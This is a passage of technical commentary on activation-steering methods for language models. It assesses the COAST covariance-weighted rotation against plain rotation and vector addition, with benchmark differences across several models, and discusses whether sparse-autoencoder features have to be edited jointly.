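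The number α sets how closely the result aligns with the target. The matrix Σ sets how heavily each change is penalized. If f is some other feature direction, the edit changes the reading for f by f·(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over all other features gives the formula above, with Σ as the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of features, so the researchers instead use the second-moment matrix as Σ, which is the average of hhᵀ over activations on reference text.

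The COAST algorithm first rotates h towards d until their alignment is α. It then moves in small steps among activations with the same length and alignment, each time in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. If all directions are equally costly, the first rotation already gives the best answer.

With this Σ, COAST avoids directions in which activations vary a lot, so it can favour combinations that natural inputs rarely produce. Suppose two coordinates have mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and we want to raise the first by 1. If we ignore the fixed length, the edit with the smallest penalty also lowers the second by 0.8. Its penalty is 0.36, compared with 1 for changing the first coordinate alone. On natural inputs, however, the second coordinate tends to rise with the first, by 0.8 on average. To stay close to natural activations, the method would need roughly the inverse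 of Σ. Whether COAST's choice is safe depends on whether later layers respond weakly to changes in the rarely used directions.

The best test of the weighting is to compare COAST with plain rotation, which differs only in treating all directions alike. Nguyen and colleagues report averages over many steering strengths, with accuracy measured on small versions of six benchmarks:

| Model | Change in steering success | Change in accuracy |
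|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.5 points | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.2 | +0.3 |

These differences are small and inconsistent. The paper's larger claims, such as an accuracy advantage of up to 20 points at equal success, come from a comparison with ordinary vector addition. Most of that advantage probably comes from rotating the activation without changing its length, because plain rotation performs about as well as COAST. The paper also finds a correlation stronger than −0.9 between the cost and benchmark accuracy, but it obtained this by varying the steering strength, and stronger steering would raise almost any measure of cost while lowering accuracy.

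*FishBack* weights directions by their effect on the output, which reduced side effects more clearly, at least before the deepest layers. This is better evidence that adjusting many directions at once is worthwhile.

### Does anything have to be edited jointly?

Whether features must be edited together depends on the goal, which may be a certain output or an activation that resembles natural ones. Knowing whether the features interact is not enough to decide. With F = x + y + xy, starting from zero, edits to x and y interact, but changing x alone can still produce any value of F. On the circle with eight SAE features, a linear readout has no interactions, but editing the neighbouring feature alone cannot bring the activation to the next point on the circle.

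The evidence that features must be edited together is weak if the goal is only to change the output. In the GPT-2 circuit, even the groups that interact most strongly have effects of their own. In the SAE results, including pairs improves predictions, but individual effects already account for most of the variance when features are removed. For steering on MMLU-Pro, better predictions of which combination works don't show that single features fail.

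The geometric argument for joint edits is stronger if the goal is a natural activation, but the decisive comparison is missing. Researchers would need to edit a single feature and, separately, a group of features that tiles a curve, adjusting the strength of each edit until both changed the target behaviour by the same amount. As a control, they would apply a joint edit of equal length with the proportions shuffled. They would then check whether the later layers stay closer to their natural activity under the properly proportioned edit than under the other two.

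Ordinary steering with a difference-of-means vector usually changes many SAE features together, raising some and lowering others in fixed proportions. Its success shows that such joint edits can work, but not how many of the features had to change.
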